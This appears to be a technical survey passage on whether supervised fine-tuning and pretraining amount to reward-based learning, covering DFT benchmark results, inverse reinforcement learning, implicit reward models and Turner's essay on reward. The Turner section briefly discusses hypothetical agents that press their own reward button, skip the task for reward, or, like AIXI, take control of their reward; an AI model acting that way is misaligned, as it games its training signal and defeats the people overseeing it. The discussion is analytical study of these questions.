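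The researchers trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 math problems with worked solutions, and averaged the accuracy over five benchmarks and 16 runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.92 before fine-tuning, 18.01 after SFT and 31.58 after DFT. On the difficult OlympiadBench problems, SFT lowered the model's score from 15.88 to 12.63, and DFT raised it to 27.08. DFT also beat SFT on the other four models. It came out ahead at all four learning rates that the researchers tried, which makes it less likely that SFT did worse because of a badly chosen learning rate.

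DFT's advantage over SFT on math has held up, but results outside math are mixed. Li, He and colleagues repeated the math comparison on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, training small add-ons while keeping the original weights frozen. Over three runs, DFT averaged 32.31 and SFT averaged 15.41.

| Task and model | Before | SFT | DFT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 | Zhu and colleagues |
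| Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Factual questions from web users | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 | Wu and colleagues |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 26.38 | 30.19 | 32.81 | Li, He and colleagues |
| Code, Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.70 | 45.72 | 40.04 | Li, He and colleagues |

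Wu and colleagues attribute DFT's failure on factual questions to its weighting of each token by the probability the model assigns to it. This reinforces what the model already predicts and barely teaches new facts, which start with a low probability. Zhu and colleagues found that in medical training, DFT moved the model far from its starting point as it concentrated on a shrinking share of the examples. They added a penalty for moving away from the original model, which raised the medical average at 10,000 examples to 42.03.

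The same tendency appears at the junction. Because DFT maximizes the reward for matching the record, its average step over the drivers favors left even when the policy already matches them at 0.7 left and 0.3 straight. It keeps favoring left until the policy never goes straight.

### What the gain shows about the reward reading

Wu and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning description serves "solely as a theoretical lens", and they show in an appendix that DFT is equivalent to maximizing the target's probability directly. So DFT's success doesn't by itself show that SFT was a faulty kind of reinforcement learning, or that DFT works because it fixed the reward.

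That second description explains the gain about as well without a reward. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives across 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. Objectives that give less weight to unlikely tokens, including the plain probability that DFT maximizes, consistently outperformed the ordinary log-likelihood where the model was already strong. The log-likelihood did better where the model was weak, and no objective was consistently best for models in between. The failure on unfamiliar facts fits this pattern. The medical results fit it less well, since DFT went from worse than SFT to better when the same model was trained on more data.

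Wu and colleagues also suggest that DFT may work by ignoring noise. A worked solution contains many arbitrary choices of wording, and a model that already solves problems well may gain little from copying them. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let".

It also matters here whether the loss is weighted by whole answer or by token. The derivation concerns whole answers, so it implies multiplying each answer's loss by the probability of the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the average was 15.75, slightly below the untrained model's 15.92. A long answer has a tiny probability (200 tokens at 0.9 each come to less than one in a billion), which leaves almost no training signal. All of the gain came from weighting each token's loss separately.

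A defender can redo the derivation for single tokens, as *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) does. Each token is then a separate one-step task, as in Patel's comparison with very short episodes. But Li, He and colleagues note that training still uses teacher forcing. The model therefore doesn't face situations created by its own choices, even though the derivation averages over its choices for the next token.

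The reward reading also does not single out one correction. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats SFT as a policy gradient, but with samples that always come from the reference answer, a reward that is always 1, and a baseline (the number subtracted from the reward) of zero. On this reading, the fault in SFT is that it gives mastered and unsolved questions the same weight. The proposed fix is to use the model's current success rate as the baseline, so a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.99. DFT would give a token with a probability of 0.01 a weight of 0.01, so the two methods correct the same loss in opposite directions.

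*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026), by contrast, describes SFT, DFT and several rival methods as different ways of weighting each token's loss, without using the idea of reward at all. Its experiments support the claim that the weights matter, and the results would be the same whether the paper described the methods in terms of weights or rewards.

### From "can be rewritten as" to "is"

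The rewriting works for far more than SFT. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so for any loss computed from those probabilities, the changes in the logits add up to zero. Call these changes v, and define the reward for each action i as

R_i = v_i / π_i

The average reward under the policy is then the sum of the v_i, which is zero. A policy gradient step changes each logit by π_i times the difference between R_i and the average reward, which equals v_i. Every such loss therefore has a reward whose policy gradient step is the same as the loss's own update.

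At the bend in the road, where the policy gives left 0.67, straight on 0.24 and right 0.09, this recipe assigns a reward of about 0.5 to left and −1 to each of the others. These are the rewards from the derivation of Wu and colleagues with 1 subtracted from each, which does not change the average step. Suppose that engineers replace the driver's action in every frame with a label chosen by rolling a die. The recipe still works, but the network now earns a reward for matching the die. In a more practical case from Li, He and colleagues, training that only makes a model more certain of its predictions is also a policy gradient, with a coefficient that is positive for tokens the model already finds likely enough. They note that this signal does not identify correct actions.

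If being rewritable as a policy gradient made training reward-based, all of these procedures would be reward-based, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of training from another. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) translates in the other direction, presenting reinforcement learning as a form of supervised learning. The reasoning that makes SFT really reinforcement learning would therefore also make reinforcement learning really SFT.

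A critic might reply that SFT's reward is not an arbitrary one, because matching a good answer is a sensible thing to reward. But the reward in the derivation differs from an ordinary reward in how it gets its value. Anyone holding the reference answer can list the reward for every possible output in advance: 1 for that exact text and 0 for the rest. If the reference solution ends "so x = 4" and the model writes "therefore x is 4", the model earns nothing, although the answer is right. Wu and colleagues compare DFT's uniform reward with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, but a checker of that kind would accept both sentences. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a demonstrator's choices, is a separate matter.)

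The importance weight makes the reward even more unusual, because it depends on how likely the model is to write the reference answer. As training raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the weighted reward for writing the answer falls from 100 to 2, although neither the question nor the answer has changed. An ordinary reward can also change with circumstances, but this one changes only because the model has become more likely to receive it. The model receives 1/π with probability π, so its expected weighted reward is exactly 1 for every policy, and training cannot increase it. Li, He and colleagues make the same point, noting that the rewritten expression is not the derivative of an expected reward that includes the weight.

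Finally, the match reward doesn't measure consequences. If the recorded driver turned left into a ditch, turning left still gets a reward of 1. This remains true under DFT, even though DFT removes the weight and follows a true policy gradient. No weights based on the policy's own probabilities can add information about what happened after the turn.

### Evaluation through the choice of examples

That information can enter before training starts, when somebody decides which examples to keep. This is why Qin and Springenberg's title refers to curated data, and their proof needs the filter to define the reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1.

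Robotics benchmarks show that using reward to select training data can greatly improve a network that learns only by imitation. Researchers trained networks by behavior cloning on records from a reinforcement learning run in which a simulated robot had performed with varying success. In the results that Qin and Springenberg list, cloning all the records of a one-legged hopping robot gave a score of 18.1, while cloning only the tenth with the highest reward gave 75.9. For a two-legged walker, the scores were 26.0 and 62.5.

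Filtering can hurt performance because it leaves less data to learn from. In a simulated kitchen task, cloning a collection in which every demonstration was successful scored 62.5, while cloning only the top 5% of that collection scored 28.9.

Filtering also discards the information in failures. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always does, and the data come from a policy that pulls each equally often. After the filter removes the failures, two thirds of the remaining pulls are on the right. A policy cloned from these data pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, compared with 3/4 for the original policy and 1 for the best policy. The only sign of the left lever's failures in the filtered data is that left appears less often.

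Repeating the procedure, with the clone generating new pulls and the filter removing the failures, doubles the odds in favor of right each time, so the share of right pulls rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9. The filter causes all of this shift, because copying unfiltered samples would not consistently move the share either way.

Wu and colleagues ran one round of this on a language model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote four answers to each of 100,000 math questions, and a program kept the correct ones, about 140,000 of the 400,000. Ordinary SFT on these answers raised the model's average from 15.92 to 23.97, more than SFT on the reference solutions did. DFT on the same answers raised it to 35.43. Keeping only the correct answers gave the model evaluative feedback on its own actions, even though an ordinary supervised program updated the weights.

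Developers of agents use the same approach. *CUA-Master* (2026) first fine-tunes a computer-use model on verified task runs. Each round adds newly collected runs and restarts from the same base model. It then applies reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs that check whether the task succeeded. Outcome checks are therefore used first to select training examples and later to score attempts directly.

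It matters whose outcomes the filter uses. An agent's verified runs show how its own actions turned out. The 1,000 reasoning traces in Qin and Springenberg's experiment came from a different model, so their selection reflects the quality of that model's work and the preferences of the people who curated them. A network trained on these traces learns from evaluated examples, but its own outputs were never evaluated. The same is true of a driving model trained to imitate recorded drives after engineers have removed the crashes.

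An example with a high score also may not be good for the learner. In a coding experiment, Wu and colleagues chose the highest-rated response to each of 10,000 prompts. SFT on these responses lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval programming test from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that data with high reward scores impaired the mathematical reasoning of small models under both SFT and DFT. The score rates the text, and a small model may be unable to use text that a larger model or a human rater scores highly.

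## Reading rewards and action values out of a trained predictor

Another argument against the term "value-free" concerns the trained network rather than its training updates. Even if the loss is not a reward, training may produce a network that acts as if it were pursuing one, and it might be possible to calculate that reward from the network's output probabilities.

The calculation comes from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which looks for a reward that would make observed behavior a good choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a policy that earns a lot of it. Suppose a driver regularly takes a toll-free road that is ten minutes slower than the toll road. A cloned policy would learn to take the slower road. IRL might infer that the driver minds the toll more than the ten minutes, and predict a switch to the faster road if the toll were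 removed.

Behavior alone doesn't determine the reward. For example, if every action earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods therefore assume that the demonstrator balances reward against randomness in a specific way, which links rewards to action probabilities through a softmax.

### Logits as action values

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is the average of −log π, and it is zero for a policy that always does the same thing. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, a policy's score is its reward plus its entropy. (A constant called the temperature usually multiplies the entropy. Here it is 1.) In a single situation where action a has the Q-value Q_a, the best policy maximizes

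Σ π_a Q_a − Σ π_a log π_a

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another makes no difference to the score, so Q_a − log π_a must be the same number for every action. Call that number V. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

log π_a = Q_a − V, where V = log Σ exp(Q_a)

V is also the best score available, so it serves as the value of the situation. The policy is a softmax with Q-values in place of logits. At the bend in the road, the logits 2, 1 and 0 could be Q-values. V is then 2.41, and the log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

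When an action leads to further choices, its Q-value includes the value of the next situation s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Researchers call these "soft" values because they count future entropy along with future reward.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the identity to language models. Each token is an action, and the next situation is the text so far with that token added. The logits can stand in for Q, and rearranging the last equation gives the reward for each token, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). This step builds on *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), an imitation learning method that uses a one-to-one relationship between rewards and soft Q-functions. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

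The paper mainly studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. But its conclusion about logits doesn't depend on DPO or any other training.

### Nearly every policy is optimal for some reward

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and let the reward for each action be its log probability:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

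Then π is the optimal policy for this reward, and the value of every situation is zero. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where no reward remains and V is 0. In any earlier situation, suppose that all the situations that could come next have a value of 0. Then Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + 0, and

V(s) = log Σ exp(log π(a | s)) = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0

The optimal policy is exp(Q − V), which equals π. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the start.

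At the bend, the cloned policy's average reward is −0.83 and its entropy is 0.83, so its score is 0. Always steering left has a higher average reward, −0.41, but its entropy is 0, so its score is only −0.41. In general, a policy's score is the negative of its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π.

In this construction, these rewards of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 are the three actions' cross-entropy losses with the sign reversed. But the reward comes from the policy, so it can't explain why the network has that policy.

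Softmax gives every action some probability, so the proof covers every network with a softmax output. An untrained policy with all three logits at 0 is optimal for a reward of −1.10 on every action. A network trained on random labels is also optimal for a reward equal to its own log probabilities, and so is one that gives steering into the ditch a probability of 0.9. Being optimal for some reward therefore doesn't distinguish a network that has learned to pursue something from one that has learned nothing.

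A value estimate ought to distinguish a car on a dry road from a car sliding towards a ditch, but under this reward both situations have a value of 0. The Q-values are just the log probabilities, so they add no forecast to the policy. A network might still compute forecasts in its internal activations, but the identity uses only its outputs.

### Two rewards for one policy

The log-probability reward is only one of many rewards that make a model's policy optimal. Suppose a model answers "Is the moon made of rock?" with two tokens. It starts with "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, then adds a period or an exclamation mark with equal probability. Here are two such rewards for this policy.

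| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Reward paid only at the end | Reward with a bonus after "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Nothing | No | 0.2 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Yes | Either mark | 0.5 each | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| No | Either mark | 0.5 each | −2.30 | 1.31 |

Under the end-only reward, the value after "Yes" is log(2 × exp(−0.92)), or −0.22, and the value after "No" is −1.61. The first token has no reward of its own, so these are also the Q-values of "Yes" and "No", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the reward with a bonus, the value after "Yes" is 0 and the value after "No" is 2. The Q-value of "No" is −3.61 + 2, or −1.61, and the Q-value of "Yes" is −0.22, both the same as under the end-only reward.

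Both rewards give the same policy, but they rank the two positions in opposite order. Having written "Yes" is better than having written "No" under the end-only reward and worse under the other. Nobody could tell from the model's probabilities which of these values it holds, if any.

This freedom follows a general rule called *potential-based shaping*. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing the optimal policy, because the additions cancel along the way. In a language model, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the freedom corresponds to adding the same number to every logit in one situation, which changes V but not the probabilities. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine V.

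The total reward for a complete answer is less arbitrary. Both rewards in the table give −0.92 for each answer beginning with "Yes" and −2.30 for each answer beginning with "No", which are the log probabilities of the complete answers. For a given temperature, the policy determines the total for each answer to a prompt, up to a constant shared by all the answers. The totals therefore rank complete answers by how likely the model is to write them.

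The two rewards would lead to different choices if circumstances changed, for example if the answer now had to stop after one token. An agent that had learned the end-only reward would become indifferent and choose "Yes" half the time. An agent that had learned the other reward would lose the bonus after "No" and choose "Yes" about 97% of the time. A network that had only learned the probabilities would still choose "Yes" 80% of the time. We learn something new about a network by reading a reward out of it when that reward lets us correctly predict how the network responds to a change like this.

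### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, make the stronger claim that SFT is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, the method in *IQ-Learn*. They argue that SFT therefore learns a token-level reward that explains the demonstrations.

Entropy-regularized IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score as far as possible above the learner's policy, while the policy adjusts to score well under that reward. A penalty on the reward, called a regularizer, usually keeps it from growing without limit. *IQ-Learn* replaces this two-sided search with a search over Q-functions. Without a regularizer, the quantity to maximize is the average over demonstrations of

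Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0)

For an answer of two tokens, the value after the last token is 0, so the expression is

[Q(s_0, a_0) − V(s_1)] + Q(s_1, a_1) − V(s_0)

Regrouping the terms gives

[Q(s_0, a_0) − V(s_0)] + [Q(s_1, a_1) − V(s_1)]

By the identity, each bracket is the log probability of a demonstrated token. The same holds for longer answers, so the sum is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. The equivalence is correct, but the regrouping also removes all information about how V changes from one situation to the next. The resulting loss depends only on probabilities, so any of the rewards in the table would fit it equally well.

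Li and colleagues also prove a bound meant to show that the recovered reward is at least as stable as the policy:

reward error ≤ (1/μ) × policy error

The policy error measures how much the learner's choice frequencies differ from the demonstrator's. The constant μ measures the curvature of the regularizer, which must be *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. But the equivalence with SFT assumes no regularizer, so μ is 0 and the bound would require dividing by zero.

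Without the regularizer, the search cannot single out a reward at the junction where 70% of drivers turn left. Suppose a cloned policy turns left only 60% of the time. With a reward of x for turning left and 0 for going straight, the drivers' average reward exceeds the clone's by 0.1x. This gap grows without limit as x increases, so no reward is best. Once the clone also turns left 70% of the time, the gap is 0 for every x, and all rewards are equally good.

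Adding a strongly convex regularizer doesn't fix the proof. The proof assumes that the policy matches the demonstrator exactly at the solution, and uses this to show that the regularizer's slope there is zero. But a strongly convex function has zero slope only at its minimum. With the usual squared penalty, the minimum is zero reward everywhere, and the best policy for that reward is as random as possible. That policy can't match the demonstrator unless the demonstrator also chose at random. The bound therefore doesn't show that SFT recovers a stable reward, although the recovered reward could still be useful in practice.

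### Extending the claim to pretraining

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the reading to pretraining. They write the next-token objective with the logits labeled f and an IRL objective with the action values labeled Q, and observe that the two have the same maximum. They conclude that pretrained logits are soft Q-values and that pretraining builds an implicit reward. But the two formulas are the same because the IRL objective in their proof is the log probability of the recorded tokens. The proof therefore shows only that one can call the logits Q-values, which is also true of an untrained model.

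Chen and colleagues also argue that the recovered reward is unique because softmax forces the probabilities to add up to 1. The two-token answer is a counterexample. Adding 5 to both logits after "No" leaves the probabilities at 0.5 each and the loss unchanged, but it raises V there by 5 and changes the implied rewards.

They acknowledge that the signal from pretraining "primarily measures statistical likelihood rather than deductive soundness," so a common mistake in the training text would earn a high reward. To correct for this, their method samples 64 answers to each question, keeps those that pass a check, and combines them into a guide. It then adds a reward term for moving closer to this guide. In the final formula, the value terms cancel, and the only part that comes directly from pretraining is the log probability of each token.

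The method raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.2% to 65.2%. EndoRM, a rival method that also takes its reward from the model, reached 53.9%. Without the guide, the first method still reached 61.2%, but its published algorithm computes rewards only along answers that passed the check. The improvement therefore reflects evaluative feedback on the model's own answers as well as whatever reward was already in its logits.

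### Using a recovered reward to improve a policy

A recovered reward could prove its worth by improving the policy it came from. Li and colleagues tested this with a method they call Dense-Path REINFORCE. The identity gives

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

so the log probability is a shaped version of the reward, and they use it directly without estimating V. Log probabilities are never positive, however, so every extra token lowers the total and short answers do best. To correct for this, they saved a copy of the model halfway through SFT and subtracted its log probability:

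reward = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

The fully trained model then generates its own answers, and REINFORCE adjusts each token's probability in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.

In one illustration, an employee earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 more. The researchers altered a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The erroneous "2" received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. A model that predicts worked solutions well would also give the wrong digit a low probability, so the low reward need not reflect a judgment about arithmetic.

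The main experiment used four pretrained models and 100,000 example answers, with the same prompts for SFT and the reinforcement step. GPT-4o compared the answers produced after the reinforcement step with those of the SFT model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives the win rate on the Arena-Hard prompts and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Model | Win rate, full method | Win rate, no halfway copy | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, full method | MT-Bench, no halfway copy |
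|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 46.4 | 5.74 | 6.01 | 5.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 44.9 | 6.83 | 7.29 | 6.59 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.7 | 40.3 | 5.23 | 5.65 | 5.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 48.1 | 5.32 | 5.54 | 5.26 |

The full method also won between 57% and 67% of comparisons on two other sets of prompts. These gains depend on the halfway copy. When the SFT model's log probability was the only reward, all four models did worse than SFT on both sets. This fits the proof above. The SFT model is already optimal for its own log probability when the objective includes entropy, and without entropy the reward favors short and predictable answers.

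The difference between the two copies measures how the second half of SFT changed the model. Tokens that became more likely get a positive reward, so the reinforcement step pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. That could improve the answers whether or not the demonstrators were pursuing the recovered reward. Two other methods train on the same demonstrations and the model's own answers without recovering token rewards this way. They also beat SFT, though usually by less.

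Keeping the value terms in the reward lowered the win rates by roughly 2 to 7 points. In theory, shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so including V should only affect how easily the model learns. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in V. V would probably be noisy if SFT did not train it to be accurate.

The reward's timing also mattered. Giving the whole sum at the end of the answer, like the end-only reward in the two-token example, lowered the win rate in every comparison. Mistral's win rate fell below 50% on all three sets of prompts. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore train a model differently, because rewards for individual tokens make it clearer which choices helped.

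### Adding what the loss leaves out

Google DeepMind researchers have measured whether rewards read from an imitator track the quality of its answers. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version of inverse soft Q-learning whose loss on each token is

−log π(a | s) + λ [V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′)]²

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The bracket is the implied reward, with a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of future rewards. Squaring it penalizes large rewards and ties each value to the next, as temporal-difference learning does. The equivalence with SFT leaves out this kind of regularizer. When λ is 0, only cross-entropy remains.

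The researchers had models write answers, added up the implied rewards for each answer, and compared the totals with standard measures of quality. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the totals put the answers in the same order as the measure, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Task and measure | With the penalty | Cross-entropy only |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
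| Translation, BLEU score | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Grade-school math, correct answers with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The rewards from ordinary supervised training were uninformative on all three tasks. The comparison may be somewhat harsh, because it pools answers to different prompts and cross-entropy leaves the value at the start of each answer arbitrary. Comparing several answers to the same prompt might reveal more. The version with the penalty also had an advantage because its training included some of the model's own answers, which it could contrast with the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues found this contrast important for consistent correlations. Even so, cross-entropy alone did not produce the informative rewards, which came from a different training method.

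Robotics researchers add an assumption about unfamiliar situations. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) starts from a cloned policy and defines the reward for an action as the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that action to a default probability. The cloned policy is optimal for this reward by construction, which the paper calls coherence. The agent then improves by interacting with its surroundings to collect this reward.

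For this to work, the cloned policy must return to the default in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Every action in an unfamiliar situation then earns 0, while the demonstrator's usual actions in familiar situations earn a positive reward, so an agent in an unfamiliar situation can gain by returning to a familiar one. The reward therefore contains information that the demonstrated actions alone did not supply. An ordinary network may make confident predictions in situations absent from its training data, so the designers have to build in the return to the default.

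*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to larger pretrained policies. It cites a theorem that if the cloned policy is optimal for the true reward, the coherent reward is a shaped version of the true reward and so has the same optimal policy. A clone of the driver who steered into a ditch isn't optimal, and its recovered reward will also favor steering into the ditch.

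### How implicit reward models generalize

Researchers have studied log-probability rewards most closely in models trained on preferences. An *implicit reward model* scores an answer by the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a reference model, usually the model that training started from. Training on pairs of answers raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Each pair includes a judgment of which answer is better, which cross-entropy training on recorded text lacks. The experiments therefore show how well log probabilities can represent an evaluation supplied in training, but not whether pretraining creates one.

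Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a summary of a post about a $38,000 entry-level job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit reward identified both errors. If log probability acts as a reward, searching for likely summaries should find better ones. Searching with five candidates at a time, instead of building just one, raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, however, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, a familiar result of optimizing an imperfect reward too strongly.

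An implicit reward can also score answers that the model can't produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It chose the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time on new examples but never generated a correct route itself. This is possible because the reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. Raising the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to ten in a billion gives that route a high reward, although the model will almost never write it.

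Rewording causes many more errors in implicit reward models. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The implicit reward models chose the agreeing paraphrase only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Explicit reward models calculate a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. When trained on the same data, they chose the agreeing paraphrase every time.

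The supervised update y − π helps explain the failure because it lowers the most likely alternatives the most. If the preferred answer begins with "Yes", training may push down "Sure", even though it means the same thing. An explicit reward model can instead give the two answers similar scores because their internal representations are similar.

The same researchers then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger sets of preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50.

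| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Similar answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math answers in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, the implicit models did worse than the explicit models on ordinary chat answers but better on math and code. After training on math, they matched the explicit models on similar problems, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the form of the answers changed. Razin and colleagues attribute the losses to a reliance on particular tokens, but they do not explain why implicit models sometimes transfer better to a new subject.

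## Being shaped by an objective and pursuing it

Pretraining lowers a network's loss on an enormous number of tokens, so a critic can argue that the finished network must be aiming at a low loss, regardless of what reward can be inferred from its probabilities. People often make the same argument about reward in reinforcement learning, where researchers have examined it more closely.

Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) separates two roles that people expect reward to play when they use reinforcement learning to explain natural behavior. Reward has to supply the signals that update an agent's value estimates, and it has to be the target that the agent is ultimately trying to obtain. In a textbook model, one number plays both roles. When a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, a reward of 1 raises its value estimate for the sound, and rewards of this kind are also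 what the mouse is trying to get.

De Font-Reaulx argues that, in living things, the signal that drives learning is different from the target the mind pursues. If the target is an innate signal that food or injury sets off, then science and love are only ways of producing that signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it directly. If the target is whatever people have come to care about, such as proving a theorem, the theory no longer explains how they came to care about it. De Font-Reaulx's solution treats the signal as evidence about a separate quantity that the mind estimates and tries to increase, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. This is a philosophical proposal without experimental support, but the distinction also applies to a training loss. The loss drives the network's updates, but whether the network also treats it as a target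 is an open question.

### Turner's argument about reward

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, begins the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* with what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, the reward only scales the change in the logits. In an ordinary setup, the training program calculates the reward after the network has acted and uses it to adjust the weights. The network never receives the reward, and its next input is just another situation. No step in the program corresponds to a model "getting" reward for a good answer, although people describe training that way.

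Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as one that moves the arm when trash is in view. If the robot later worked out that the button changes its weights, it could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to start pressing it, because the computations that training has strengthened so far concern trash.

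The essay's main prediction is about reward optimizers, agents that reliably choose to get reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task unrewarded. Such a robot would press the button and leave the trash on the floor. The definition refers only to choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner expects trained agents to care about reward at most weakly, the way many people care about pleasure.

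Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to support the opposite view. Value iteration, for example, keeps passing the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, until even a distant reward affects what the agent does now. Turner replies that if such proofs applied to people, they would inevitably learn to cross the world for cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. The proofs require far more exploration than any real agent can do, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. This reply is stronger for robots than for software in a simulator, which can restart after a disaster, although no simulator covers every situation.

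Turner disputes the argument that agents must be optimizing reward because training selected them for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness without producing organisms that aim at it. Selection also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it in training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selection favors seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

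The selection reply refutes the claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, since selection doesn't disadvantage the reward seeker either. Estimating how likely reward-seeking is requires a theory of which computations a network forms first, and Turner admits to holding such a theory only weakly.

In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method for fine-tuning language models). These methods do no planning. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would take control of its own reward.

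The essay mentions supervised training only in passing, saying that a "similar lesson applies to the updates provided by loss signals", because those updates also reshape the network's computations.

### Levels of optimization

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 blog post by Scott Alexander, applies this lesson to language models. Evolution shaped the human genome, the genome builds a brain that learns largely by predicting its next sensation, and the structures the brain learns do the thinking. AI companies choose the training method, next-token prediction shapes the network, and the network's learned computations produce the answers. A person doing a sum uses a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, but no step in the sum concerns reproduction. Alexander acknowledges that the comparison skips a level, because evolution corresponds to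 the AI company, while next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of sensations.

Alexander's best example comes from Anthropic researchers, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. They found that Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and that it compares quantities by rotating such curves. Lowering the loss produced this computation, which uses character counts and line widths but not the loss itself.

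One such computation can't rule out that another part of a network refers to the loss. The evolutionary comparison shows only that the training objective is a poor guide to what a network computes. It doesn't show that a product of optimization never pursues the objective that shaped it, since people sometimes set out to have children.

### The same steps for a supervised loss

Much of Turner's argument applies to imitation, because there too the loss serves only to update the weights and is never an input to the network.

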